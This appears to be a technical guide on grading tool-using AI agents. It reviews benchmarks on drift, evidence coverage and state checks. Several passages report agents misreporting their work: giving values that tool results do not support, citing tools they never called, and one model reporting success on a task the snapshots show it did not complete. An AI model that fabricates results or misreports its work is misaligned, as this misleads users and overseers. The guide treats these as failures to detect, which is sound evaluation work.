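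Strong agents do make such mistakes. In *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) graded the final answers of 20 models on 1,000 tasks and had a language model diagnose each failure. In 12.0 per cent of the failures, the main fault was in how the agent combined the information it had collected. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the best models tested, failed about 21 per cent of the tasks, and this was the main fault in 25.0 per cent of those failures, or about one task in 20 overall. A grader that checked only effects could have passed many of the runs with this fault.

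### Making the recorded calls again

A recorded run can go out of date like any other answer key. DynamicMCPBench detects this with a refresh step that repeats the recorded calls on the live servers and compares the new results with the old ones. The step needs no agent or other language model. It classifies a call as identical if the result is the same, drifted if the call works but returns a different result, and broken if it fails because the schema has changed or the data is gone. Calls that fail for unknown reasons get a separate label.

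Kamiński and colleagues repeated the calls from 246 recorded runs. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33 per cent gave identical results, 67 per cent had drifted and 0.4 per cent were broken. Another 320 failed for unknown reasons, and if all of those were permanent faults, the share of broken calls would be 26 per cent. Results varied widely by subject, with developer tools returning identical results 90 per cent of the time and science and health servers only 19 per cent.

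A task can still work after one of its calls has drifted. Share prices change every day, for example, but an agent can still meet the checkpoint for one year of price history, although it would fail a value checkpoint that contains yesterday's price. The tester can check whether drift has broken a task by grading the new results against the old checkpoints, as the software did when it created the task.

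In the shop, the refresh step would report broken calls in versions B and C, because a tool or parameter no longer exists. In version D, it would report drift, because `get_order_items` now returns $50 instead of $40. That warning could get lost among hundreds of harmless changes on a live server, but nothing should drift on a test copy of the shop with fixed data, so even one changed price deserves attention there.

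Because the refresh step reruns old calls, it misses shortcuts that new tools make possible, so the tester has to let the explorer attempt the goal again whenever the servers gain tools. It also skips servers where a call could change data, so the tester has to repeat tasks such as refunds in a sandbox and reset it afterwards.

This job belongs to the people who maintain the test, because someone still has to decide what to do when a result changes. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, within months of its release. They found defects in 28 tasks, and 43 per cent of those had drifted. Cheaper language models often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, so the researchers relied on rerunning the reference solutions. Some of the proposed repairs only hid the symptom, for instance by loosening a text pattern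 in the test, so a maintainer reviewed each repair before release.

For a company's own tools, it makes sense to run a refresh on the test copy before each update goes live. Other companies' servers can change without warning, so a tester should check those regularly, such as once a week. Repeating the calls takes little compute because it doesn't require a model. Kamiński and colleagues retried failed calls only once and couldn't tell a dead server from a brief fault, so it is better to spread several retries over a day. A tester should also run a refresh just before comparing agents, whatever the schedule.

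If a task no longer works, the maintainer can record a new run, correct the checkpoint or retire the task. The maintainers of the web-agent benchmark introduced in *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) log every change as a new version and archive the old one, so that earlier scores still make sense. An agent that ran on the old version has to run again on the new one before its results are compared with those of agents that ran there.

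## Checking that the agent obtained the facts and used them

Once the list of required facts is up to date, the grader must decide from the trajectory whether the agent obtained and used them. Suppose a customer asks the price of a well-known pair of headphones, which the shop sells for $299. The model probably saw this price in training, because it is also the manufacturer's recommended price. In a good run, the price appears in a tool result, the agent relies on that result, and the reply states the price correctly. A run can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

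| Run | Price in a tool result? | Agent relied on it? | Correct reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the headphones, replies "$299" | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Calls no tool, replies "$299" from memory | No | No | Yes |
| Looks up the headphones, replies with an old price it remembers, "$349" | Yes | No | No |
| Looks up the headphones, miscopies the price as "$229" | Yes | Yes | No |

The agent that answers from memory is right today, but it would still give the same answer if the shop cut the price. The agent in the first run may have the same weakness. It looked up the price, but it could have ignored the result and answered from memory, and the trajectory would look the same. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Evidence to Action* that a trajectory shows what information an agent had and what it did, but not what the model relied on internally. A grader can therefore check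 the first and third columns by reading the run. To learn about the second, the tester has to change what the tool returns and run the agent again.

### What the agent had seen when it acted

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the relevant information web agents have seen. Its benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten purpose-built websites, including a shop, a mail service and a code repository. The agents click, type and scroll as a person would. A program holds each site's state and decides what its pages display, so it can log every piece of information that has appeared on an agent's screen without anyone annotating the runs by hand.

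Each task combines a template, such as adding a bag to the cart, with randomly chosen conditions, such as a price of at most $300 and a rating of at least 3.5. The software then stocks the site with exactly one item that meets all the conditions. It can also add decoys, which look the same as the target in a list of results but differ in a detail shown only on the item's own page, such as the seller.

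For each task, rules written for that site produce a set of information constraints, C. These are the fields, items and comparisons that could help an agent decide. The rules take into account the task's template, the type of reasoning it needs and the information the agent lacks at the start. A second set of rules lists the fields that each type of page displays. An agent satisfies a constraint when it opens a page with the information. It can also do so by searching for the decisive value, if the target remains in the results. Coverage after step t is

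COV(t) = constraints in C satisfied by step t ÷ all constraints in C

Suppose a task has three constraints, for a bag's price, rating and seller. An agent adds a bag to the cart from the list of results, which shows only the price and rating, so its coverage is 2/3. If it then opens the bag's page, its coverage rises to 1, but the seller's name can no longer affect its choice. Chung and colleagues therefore measure coverage at the commit step, the first time the agent does something final, such as placing an order or declaring the task done. The same rule suits agents that call tools, since opening an invoice after issuing a refund doesn't show that the agent had grounds for the refund when it issued it.

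The set of constraints is deliberately broad, so an agent can succeed without satisfying all of them. Chung and colleagues made sure the reference solution to each task satisfies every constraint before it commits, so full coverage is always possible. In 226 tasks, the first page already displays everything, so coverage can't distinguish between agents.

| Agent | Passed | Found the right item | Passed after finding it | Coverage at the commit step |
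|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 79.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2% | 66.3% | 86.7% | 89.1% |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 82.7% | 89.4% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3% | 91.0% | 93.7% | 96.3% |

The three small agents passed only about a third of the tasks, although they had seen more than three-quarters of the relevant information. One reason is that coverage gives every constraint the same weight. An agent that has seen two facts out of three may have missed the one that separates the target from a decoy. Another reason is that agents sometimes failed even after finding the right item, and the small ones did so about a quarter of the time.

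The breakdown also shows differences between agents with nearly the same pass rates. Of the three, Fara took the fewest steps and saw the least information. UI-TARS saw the most and found the right item most often, but was the least reliable at completing the task.

Chung and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs of the same task from the last point they shared. When the agent in the failed run committed too early, it had most often skipped opening an item or moving to another page. Decoys made these omissions harmful. When the number of decoys rose from one to three, the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic kept about 90 per cent of their success at finding the target, while the other four agents lost 26 to 49 per cent of theirs.

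The pass rates in the table slightly overstate how often agents completed the task. Some models, such as Fara, often found the right item but never took the final action, such as placing the order. The benchmark still counts these runs as passes if the agent gathered enough information.

Coverage also measures what the page displayed, which may be more than the agent took in. Tool results have the same limitation, since a price on line 900 of a long result counts as obtained even if the model overlooked it.

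### Usable results, correct arguments and traceable references

*Lightweight Tool Probing* describes a way to help agents use unfamiliar tools. Before any task, a model tries the tools in a sandbox and saves what they return. Later, whenever it has to choose a call, the software shows it up to three short excerpts from those results. To find out where the excerpts help, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, score each run on how many of the task's requirements the agent covered. A requirement counts only once the user has asked for it, and it then has to pass three tests, each stricter than the last:

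- **Response (r):** the agent made one of the listed valid calls, and the result was neither empty nor an error.
- **Argument (p):** the call also met the constraints on its arguments.
- **Binding (b):** every listed argument also had a proper source, either a fixed value or an earlier result in the same run.

Each test gives a score of 1 or 0, and the run's three scores are the averages over its N requirements:

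R = (1/N) × Σ r, P = (1/N) × Σ p, B = (1/N) × Σ b

Because the tests are nested, B can't exceed P, and P can't exceed R. In version A of the shop, an agent that calls `list_orders` without a month gets a usable response but fails the argument test. An agent that sets the month to March but makes up the customer number could pass the argument test but fail the binding test.

In one recorded task, the agent had to set a travel budget in US dollars. It looked up the fare and the exchange rate but set the budget to 15,400, the amount in pounds. Its response score was 1, but its argument and binding scores were 0.5. In a second run with the excerpts, the same model converted the sum to 22,000 dollars and scored 1 on all three. A grader that checked only whether the agent had obtained the exchange rate would have missed the difference.

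The requirements still list the valid calls for each task, so this method falls between call matching and information-based grading. Like call matching, it gives 0 to the correct run in version B of the shop until someone adds the new route to the requirements, and it gives full marks to the wrong run in version D. It also doesn't grade the final reply.

On 800 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, the excerpts raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 41.75 to 49.75 per cent, while using 9 per cent more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). In a later set of three paired runs, the average gain was 6.3 points. EasyTool, an older method that rewrites the tools' documentation, reached 48.4 per cent, which isn't significantly different from the result with the excerpts, but it used about twice as many tokens as the agent without help. The next table compares the success rates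 of four of the methods with their coverage.

| Method | Tasks solved | R | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 41.75% | 0.843 | 0.788 | 0.594 |
| RSIAgent | 44.38% | 0.855 | 0.798 | 0.601 |
| Play2Prompt | 46.13% | 0.795 | 0.770 | 0.566 |
| Lightweight Tool Probing | 49.75% | 0.848 | 0.797 | 0.598 |

Average coverage is a poor way to rank these methods. Success rose by eight points with the excerpts, but no coverage score rose by more than 0.01. The agent solved more tasks with Play2Prompt than without help, but its coverage was lower on all three scores.

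Coverage is more informative about single tasks. The excerpts turned 121 failures into successes, and the argument score on those tasks rose by an average of 0.165. They also turned 58 successes into failures, and the score on those tasks fell by 0.225. For six models working without the excerpts, Mao and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen success had a higher argument score than a randomly chosen failure. The figure ranged from 66 per cent for DeepSeek to 86 per cent for Qwen3-8B; chance would give 50 per cent.

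The scores can still be misleading for a single run. One agent bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for and corrected itself later. It failed the task but scored 1 on all three measures. Another agent completed its task but scored only 0.83, 0.83 and 0.67. A tester can therefore use these scores to find where a run went wrong, but not to decide whether it passed.

### Results that contain no answer

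A tool can also report success and return text that doesn't contain the fact. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked an agent for exact values, such as a bank balance, and made every tool result unusable. The right response was to tell the user that the lookup had failed. With a typical system prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash misled the user in 14.1 per cent of 688 cases, nearly always by stating a value that the result didn't support.

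How the tool failed made a large difference:

| What the tool returned | Misleading replies |
|---|---|
| An error or a timeout | 0% |
| "ok", but with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "ok", but with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", but without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "ok", but with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "ok", but with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "ok", but with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

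A grader has to check that the result contains the value itself. If it accepted any non-empty result without an error, it would count a redacted balance as obtained. This matters after a software update, because a tool that has lost access to a field may still return "ok" with a blank or a placeholder in place of the data.

Sethi and colleagues reduced misleading replies to 0.87 per cent by adding a sentence to the prompt telling the model to declare whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered. The declaration was accurate at least 99.7 per cent of the time, and a grader could read it automatically. But the prompt sentence also changes the agent's behaviour, so a tester should add it only if the deployed agent will have it too.

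### Changing the result to test reliance

An agent can get the right value by looking up the wrong item. In SafeActBench, a set of 656 test cases, Lin and colleagues keep an "evidence ledger", which records each fact with the call that supplied it and the item it describes. Suppose an agent has to refund charge C2, which is $49.99, but looks up only charge C1, which is also $49.99. The agent may refund the right amount, but the run fails because the ledger contains no evidence about C2.

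The ledger shows only what was available to the agent. To test how much agents depended on this information, Lin and colleagues took 43 cases that called for a single action and made one decisive record unavailable. Three agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but they still acted in about half of the runs. In 22 of the cases, the researchers also changed a field so that the action was no longer allowed, and the agents acted 55 to 70 points less often. The evidence clearly influenced the agents, but when an agent reads a record and then acts correctly, there is a fair chance that it would have acted without the record.

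For questions with a factual answer, the tester can replace the true value with one that the model is unlikely to guess. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, did this in 750 tasks about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each tool returned a value that differed from the one a model would probably remember, so an agent that answered from memory gave itself away. Another 250 tasks needed no tool. The benchmark separates three kinds of failure:

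- **Tool-Skip:** the agent never makes a valid call.
- **Result-Ignore:** the agent calls the tool but doesn't use what it returned.
- **Output-Fabrication:** the agent calls the tool but adds invented details, such as a date that the result doesn't contain.

Soni tested 19 models. The table gives the rates for five of them and the average for all 19, as percentages of the 750 tasks.

| Model | Correct | Tool-Skip | Result-Ignore | Output-Fabrication |
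|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 |
| Average of 19 models | 75.0 | 19.3 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

Skipping the tool was by far the most common failure, and a grader can detect it without a judge. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini had almost the same overall score, but GPT-5.4 Mini ignored tool results eight times as often. Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid calls. Some of their replies still cited a tool by name and gave a plausible value, so a grader can't rely on an agent's own account of where a figure came from.

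Ignored results were most common in finance, where models have seen many share prices and market values. Soni calls the remembered value a feature of the task's design, because the test can't show where a wrong answer came from. The altered value should also be believable, so for the headphones, $263 would be a better test than $3. If a tool reports that a large company's shares cost three cents, a sensible agent might question the result, and a grader could mistake its caution for ignoring the tool.

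### Whether the evidence supports the reply

In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) grade the agent's reply as well as its search. They wrote 220 tasks for real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. Each task has a checklist of the evidence an agent must see to justify its answer. For example, if a user wants compact furniture for occasional guests, the agent must find evidence that the item can serve as a bed and suits a small room. The checklists don't specify a particular product or page, so different answers can pass.

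A judging model gives each run three yes-or-no verdicts. The first, s, is whether the answer appears to complete the task. The second, e, is whether everything on the checklist appeared on the agent's screen. The third, g, is whether the evidence supports the main claims in the answer. The three scores are averages over all tasks:

- Task success rate = average of s
- Evidence success rate = average of s × e
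- Grounded success rate = average of s × e × g

| Agent | English: task | English: evidence | English: grounded | Korean: task | Korean: evidence | Korean: grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% | 81.3% | 70.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% | 56.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |

On the English tasks, Claude appeared to succeed more often than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 gave many more answers that the evidence supported. Fewer than half of Claude's apparent successes passed all three checks. Across both languages, Gemini appeared to complete 83.2 per cent of the tasks. In 12.7 per cent of all its runs, the answer looked right but Gemini had not seen the necessary evidence. In another 21.8 per cent, it had seen the evidence but made claims that went beyond it.

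In one task, a user with no technical background wanted a beginner's certificate in data analytics from Coursera, a site for online courses. The agent waited on the home page, which displayed a Google course, then recommended that course and described in detail what it contained and why it suited beginners. It never opened the course's page. The advice may well have been good, but it came from the model's memory, and the agent had not checked whether the course had changed.

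When Gemini was told not to use its own knowledge, its grounded success on the English tasks fell from 55.7 to 48.6 per cent, and its task success fell from 87.1 to 71.4 per cent. A somewhat larger share of its apparent successes had support, but it gave fewer supported answers overall.

The judge first extracts the text and visual details from the agent's screenshots and labels each piece of evidence. It then splits the answer into claims and attaches evidence labels and quotations to each claim and checklist item. Finally, it decides whether the quoted evidence is enough. When it extracted the evidence first, the judge agreed with people on 89 to 97 per cent of decisions, depending on the length of the run, compared with 58 to 72 per cent when it worked from the screenshots directly.

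Nam and colleagues also checked the judge and the checklists in other ways:

- On a sample of 126 runs, the judge agreed with human labels 91.3 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned visual evidence.
- Three annotators reviewed all 27 Gemini runs that the judge had marked as successful without the necessary evidence. In 25 of them, all three agreed that evidence was missing.
- Two annotators independently wrote checklists for 50 of the tasks, and a third found that they required the same evidence in 48.

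The review of the 27 runs tests only whether the judge wrongly flagged answers as unsupported. It can't reveal unsupported answers that the judge accepted, although the sample of 126 runs should include some. In the Coursera example, the judge first accepted the course's title as evidence of what the course teaches, and the researchers corrected that decision by hand.

The judge's instructions also require it to reject a stated reason that the evidence only suggests. That rule would be a problem in the shop, where the agent has to work out the cheapest purchase from two prices. A tester who adopts this approach should accept a calculation or comparison when the evidence contains all of its inputs.

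### Grading the answer alone

MCP-Atlas grades only the final answer, against a list of reference claims. Bandi and colleagues wrote an average of 4.7 claims per task, each a single fact that an expert had confirmed from the tools' results. A judging model gives each claim 1 if the answer fulfils it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 otherwise. The task's score is the average across its claims, and 0.75 or above is a pass. Bandi and colleagues also provide a reference trajectory for each task, but they use it only to confirm that the task is solvable and to diagnose failures. An agent can therefore use renamed tools or take a shortcut without losing marks.

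Partial credit can pass a reply that gets the most important claim wrong. Suppose the claims for the March question are that the customer ordered two items in March, paid $40 for the kettle, paid $25 for the lamp, and paid least for the lamp. A reply that gets the first three right but names the kettle as the cheapest scores 0.75 and passes. The tester can prevent this by requiring the most important claim to be correct. Claims outside the list also don't affect the score, so an agent can add an invented delivery date without lowering it.

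Like any grade based on the answer alone, the score can't show whether the agent looked up the answer or guessed it. Bandi and colleagues examined the trajectories of failed runs and found that 18.7 per cent of failures came mainly from stopping too early and 10.5 per cent from using no tools. For o3 Pro, using no tools accounted for 40.1 per cent of failures. However, they diagnosed only failed runs, so a lucky guess that passes goes unnoticed. They recommend checking the final answer against the evidence in the trajectory.

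### A procedure for grading a run

A tester can combine these methods without building a special website or writing a list of valid calls. The grader needs the required facts, the numbered tool results and the reply.

1. **Set the cut-off.** Keep only the tool results that arrived before the final reply, or before the action that the facts should justify.
2. **Match values by rule.** Convert prices, dates and units to a common form, then search the results for each required fact. The value must belong to the right item and the right field. Save the number of the result and the matching text.
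3. **Send the rest to an LLM judge.** Give it only the facts that the rule couldn't find. It must return the number of a tool result and an exact quotation, and a program should confirm that the quotation appears there. If it doesn't, the fact counts as missing.
4. **Check the reply in the same way.** Split it into claims. Compare each one with the required facts to see whether it is correct, and with the tool results to see whether it has support. For a calculation, ask for a pointer to every input and let a program repeat the arithmetic.
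5. **Record the verdicts separately.** Note whether the agent obtained the facts, whether the results support the reply, and whether the reply is correct. A run passes only if all three hold.

Rules come first because they take little compute and produce the same result every time, but they miss paraphrases. In ToolFailBench, the rules alone counted an average of 71.1 per cent of runs as correct, compared with 75.0 per cent for a majority vote of the rules and two judging models. Both models disagreed with the rules' result in 8.4 per cent of cases, which changed the outcome. A tester can therefore accept a match in the right field, but shouldn't fail a run just because the rules find no match.

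The pointers also help a person spot mistakes without reading the whole run. In version D of the shop, the pointer for the lamp should lead to a result from `get_invoice`. If it leads to `get_order_items`, the grader has mistakenly found a list price.

| Run in version D | Obtained | Supported | Correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens both invoices, replies "lamp, $25" | 2/2 | Yes | Yes | Pass |
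| Opens both invoices, replies "kettle, $40" | 2/2 | No | No | Fail |
| Opens only the lamp's invoice, replies "lamp, $25" | 1/2 | No | Yes | Fail |
| Calls no tool, guesses "lamp, $25" | 0/2 | No | Yes | Fail |

None of this proves that the agent in the first row relied on the invoices. For a sample of the tasks, the tester can change the data and run the agent again. In this task, that means changing the kettle's invoice from $40 to $20 in the test copy of the shop and updating the required facts to match. An agent that relies on the invoices will now name the kettle.

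## Grading tasks with changing answers or lasting effects

A fixed list of required facts suits the question about March because the shop's past sales don't change. But if a customer asks for today's cheapest kettle, a price that the tester wrote down last week may be wrong by the time the agent runs. And if the customer asks the agent to return the lamp, the agent has to change the shop's records, so the grader has to check whether they now show the return.

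### Running a reference plan alongside the agent

One way to grade tasks with changing answers is to work out the right answer again during every test. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this for 101 tasks on live MCP servers. In one task, the agent lists the five newest open issues in a GitHub repository. In a harder one, it finds Airbnb rooms within a 12-minute walk of a basketball arena. Each task has a stored plan, a detailed chain of tool calls.

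1. OpenAI's o3 model drafts the plan from the request and the tools' descriptions.
2. People correct the plan, with help from a language model, and confirm over several trials that it gives the right answer. This took about 120 hours in total, or 70 minutes per task.
3. At test time, a reference agent, GPT-4.1, carries out the plan on the live servers using only the tools that the plan names.
4. Meanwhile, the agent under test attempts the task from the request alone, with 76 to 125 tools available.
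5. GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge. It compares the two outputs and scores the tested agent's result from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as success.

In August 2025, GPT-5 did best of 18 models, solving 58.4 per cent of the tasks and 39.0 per cent of the hard ones. On a sample of 30 tasks, the judge's scores for the results agreed closely with human experts' scores.

Prices can still change between the two runs, so the judge accepts small differences in values that fluctuate, such as $118 instead of $120 for a room. That tolerance is risky when the agent has to choose between similarly priced options. If the user wants the cheaper of two rooms priced at $118 and $120, the reply can give a slightly different price, but it must name the right room.

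The plan is also a reference trajectory, even though the tested agent doesn't have to follow it. In version C of the shop, GPT-4.1 might read the new schema and use `period`. In version B, the tools in the plan no longer exist, so the reference run would fail and the judge would compare a correct answer with its output. A tester can catch this by checking the reference run for errors first. That check wouldn't help in version D, because the old calls still work. The reference agent would wrongly name the kettle, and the judge would pass any agent that made the same mistake.

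### Fetching the current answer

Another approach is to write a program that looks up the answer after the agent has finished. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses 84 programs, called evaluators, to grade 231 tasks on 11 servers. Four check the format of the reply, 32 compare it with answers that don't change, and 48 fetch current data for tasks such as reporting the price of a flight five days from now or counting the open issues in a repository. Luo and colleagues avoided LLM judges partly because a judge's knowledge is out of date for such questions.

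GPT-5 again had the highest score in August 2025, completing 43.7 per cent of the tasks. On average, it satisfied 60.2 per cent of a task's evaluators, which means many of its failed runs were partly right. Models have improved a lot since both studies, so the scores are poor evidence about today's agents.

The evaluators can also check lasting effects. When a task is to create a repository with certain branches (parallel versions of the code), the evaluator works as follows:

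1. It calls the GitHub server's `list_branches` tool.
2. It reads the `name` field of each branch in the result.
3. It fails the agent if a required branch is missing.

This code depends on the tool's name, its parameters and its result. If `list_branches` returns an error, the evaluator reports that the branches don't exist. Renaming the tool would fail every agent that had created the branches correctly, until someone edited the evaluator. A brief outage would fail them too. The evaluator should return "undecidable" instead of failing the agent when its own call returns an error.

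If an evaluator uses the same tools as the agent, faults in those tools can affect its results too, so reading the shop's payment records directly would be safer in version D. If another company runs the service, the tester can call the underlying API, ideally one with fixed versions, like Stripe's.

### Freezing or simulating the tools

Replay keeps the data from changing at all. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, built a replay system for ToolBench, the benchmark released with ToolLLM, after finding that only 44.4 per cent of their test calls to its APIs succeeded. When an agent makes a call, the system goes through these steps:

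1. It looks for a saved response to a call with the same tool, API and arguments.
2. If it has none, it tries the real API.
3. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response, based on the API's documentation and up to five real examples.
4. It saves the new response for later runs.

By February 2024, the system held about 165,000 responses. They covered about 97 per cent of calls by models whose earlier runs had supplied some of them, but only 76 to 91 per cent of calls by newer models. When Guo and colleagues made half of the tools unavailable, the models' scores barely changed. DynamicMCPBench is stricter because its replay returns an error for any call that differs too much from the recorded ones.

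When a tool returns simulated data, the grader has to take the expected value from the response that the agent received in that run. For example, a simulated weather service may return any plausible temperature, so the grader can't compare the agent's reply with the real weather.

A simulator is also less reliable for new tools. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to imitate more than 7,000 APIs, using about 95,000 pairs of requests and responses. They scored its responses from 0 to 100 by how much wording they shared with the real ones. For successful calls, it scored 74 to 86 on APIs from its training data but only 36 on others. The best general model they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 19 on those other APIs. A newly added or redesigned tool will usually be unfamiliar to the simulator, so testers should use the real software to test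 agents on an update.

The next table shows what happens to all three methods when the shop changes but the tester leaves the grading setup as it was.

| Version | Reference plan | Evaluator that uses the shop's tools | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, one tool replaces three | The reference run fails | The evaluator's calls fail | No saved response for the new tool |
| C, `month` becomes `period` | The reference agent may adapt | The evaluator's call fails | No saved response for the new argument |
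| D, `get_order_items` returns list prices | The reference answer is wrong | The fetched answer is wrong | The agent still gets the old prices |

In the last case, replaying saved responses hides the update. That is acceptable for comparing two models on identical data, but it can't show whether either model could handle the live shop. Saved responses also work poorly for tasks that change something. If the agent cancels an order and then looks it up again, a system that matches saved responses only by tool and arguments may return the earlier response, which shows the order as still open.

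For a company's own software, the simplest solution is a test copy with fixed data and the current tools. The answers then stay the same, and the agent still encounters every change to the tools. Live evaluators make more sense for services that the tester can't copy.

### Comparing the final database with the intended one

A state check looks at what the agent left behind. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), agents handle 115 requests to a shop and 50 to an airline, with a language model playing the customer. In one task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can't do both the return and the exchange, she wants whichever saves more, but she also wants to know both amounts. The shop's rules allow only one, and the return saves more, so the agent should return the bottle.

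The grader checks that the final database is identical to the intended one, in which the shop has recorded the return and nothing else has changed. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the two amounts, "54.04" and "41.64". The agent can look up the orders in any sequence and use any wording in its replies.

Exact comparison works only if each task has a single correct outcome. If Mei didn't say where the refund should go, two good agents could leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote unclear requests, ran an agent more than 40 times on each shop task, and checked the tasks with low success rates. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* notes that later audits still found faults in some tasks and scoring rules.

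In June 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks and 35 per cent of the airline tasks. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes UI-TAU Bench, which still uses an exact match of the final database to grade up to 1,000 tasks in ten fields.

A state check still works after many changes to the tools. If the shop merged its return tools into one, the correct final database would stay the same. But the check depends on the database schema. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes τ-bench as comparing hashes, short codes calculated from the contents of the tables. If a grader stores the hash of the intended database and the developers then rename a column, the new hash may never match the stored one, even when every value is right.

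The tester could avoid this by rebuilding the intended database in the new version before each test. But in τ-bench, the annotators describe the intended outcome as a list of calls that change data, such as `return_delivered_order_items` with Mei's order number. Renaming that tool would break the rebuild. So a state check can contain a short reference trajectory, even though the grader never compares it with the agent's calls.

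### Comparing the database before and after

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, check what changed during the run instead of comparing whole databases. They built working copies of parts of four services: Slack (messages), Box (files), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. A test has five steps:

1. The software fills a new copy of the service with the starting data and saves a snapshot of every table.
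2. The agent writes code that calls the service's API, and the software redirects the calls to the copy.
3. The software takes a second snapshot and lists every record that the agent added, deleted or updated.
4. It compares this list with the task's assertions. Each assertion gives a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields and the expected number of records.
5. It looks for changes that the assertions don't explain. Apart from fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update, any such change reduces the task's score to zero.

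For example, Box contains two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy and tag the other one. One assertion checks for the deletion and another checks for the tag. If the agent also deletes an unrelated file, it gets no credit for the task.

Nine models attempted 224 tasks without any documentation for the APIs. Their scores, which give partial credit for each assertion, ranged from 38.0 for Llama 4 Scout to 88.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek completed 76 per cent of the tasks in full. The test included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash but none of the largest models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

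Thirteen of the Box tasks used hubs, a feature that Box added to its API in July 2025, after most of the models' training cutoffs. Documentation raised the average score on these tasks by 19.0 points, compared with 3.4 on the other Box tasks. In one run without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older feature, got empty results, and reported success, but the snapshots showed that it hadn't done the task.

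Yao and colleagues describe their benchmark, τ-bench, as requiring the whole database to be identical to the intended one, so an extra cancellation would fail. This conflicts with Pysklo and colleagues' claim that τ-bench misses changes to unrelated data. AppWorld, an earlier benchmark of 750 tasks, also tests for unintended changes. Agent-Diff's real advantages are that it shows which change was wrong and can accept more than one correct outcome, such as any event title that contains certain words.

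Assertions name tables and fields, so a schema change can break them. If the shop renames the `status` column of its orders to `order_state`, an assertion that requires `status` to be "cancelled" will match no record, and every correct cancellation will fail. If the shop adds a column that records which program last edited an order, the grader could also treat the new entry as an unexplained change and give every agent zero.

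A check can also pass an agent that should fail. Suppose a check counts the orders whose `status` is "cancelled" to confirm that the agent cancelled nothing. If the `status` column is missing and the software treats it as empty, the count will be zero no matter how many orders the agent cancelled.

### Writing checks that survive a new schema

A tester can reduce this problem by writing each condition in words a customer would understand and keeping the column names in separate code. The table shows how one cancellation might look before and after a redesign of the shop's database.

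| Condition | Old schema | New schema |
|---|---|---|
| The order is cancelled | `orders.status` is "cancelled" | `orders.order_state` is 4 |
| The customer got $25 back | `orders.refund` is 25.00 | A record in `refunds` has an `amount_cents` of 2500 |

The task's answer key contains only the first column. For each condition, the tester writes a small function, such as `order_is_cancelled`, which takes an order number and returns yes or no. If 40 tasks involve a cancellation, they all use that function. After the redesign, the tester edits that one function instead of the 40 tasks.

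These functions need their own tests. Before grading any agent on the new version, the tester should run `order_is_cancelled` on one cancelled order and one open order. If the function can't find a table or column, it should report an error and give no verdict. It should also read the database directly, not through the agent's tools.

The conditions should identify records by details that don't change. For example, the check should look for a return of the lamp from a particular order, not for a return number. The tester also needs a list of permitted side effects, described by meaning, such as "the time of the last edit" or "the number of lamps in stock". Nothing else should change. When the developers add a column, someone has to decide whether the agent's action may change it.

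If a grader already uses stored databases, there may be a quicker way to repair it. Developers who redesign a live database usually write a script to convert the existing data. The tester can run the same script on the stored copies of the starting database and the intended final one, then check a few records by hand.

### Choosing what to check

Most tests need a mixture of methods, because even a question that changes nothing gives the agent a chance to do damage.

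| Type of task | Required facts | State check |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about the past | Yes, from stored values | Nothing changed |
| Answer a question about current data | Yes, with values from the time of the run | Nothing changed |
| Make a change that the user has fully specified, such as a new address | Only if the agent must look something up first | The requested change and nothing else |
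| Choose something and then act | Yes, before the action | The right action and nothing else |
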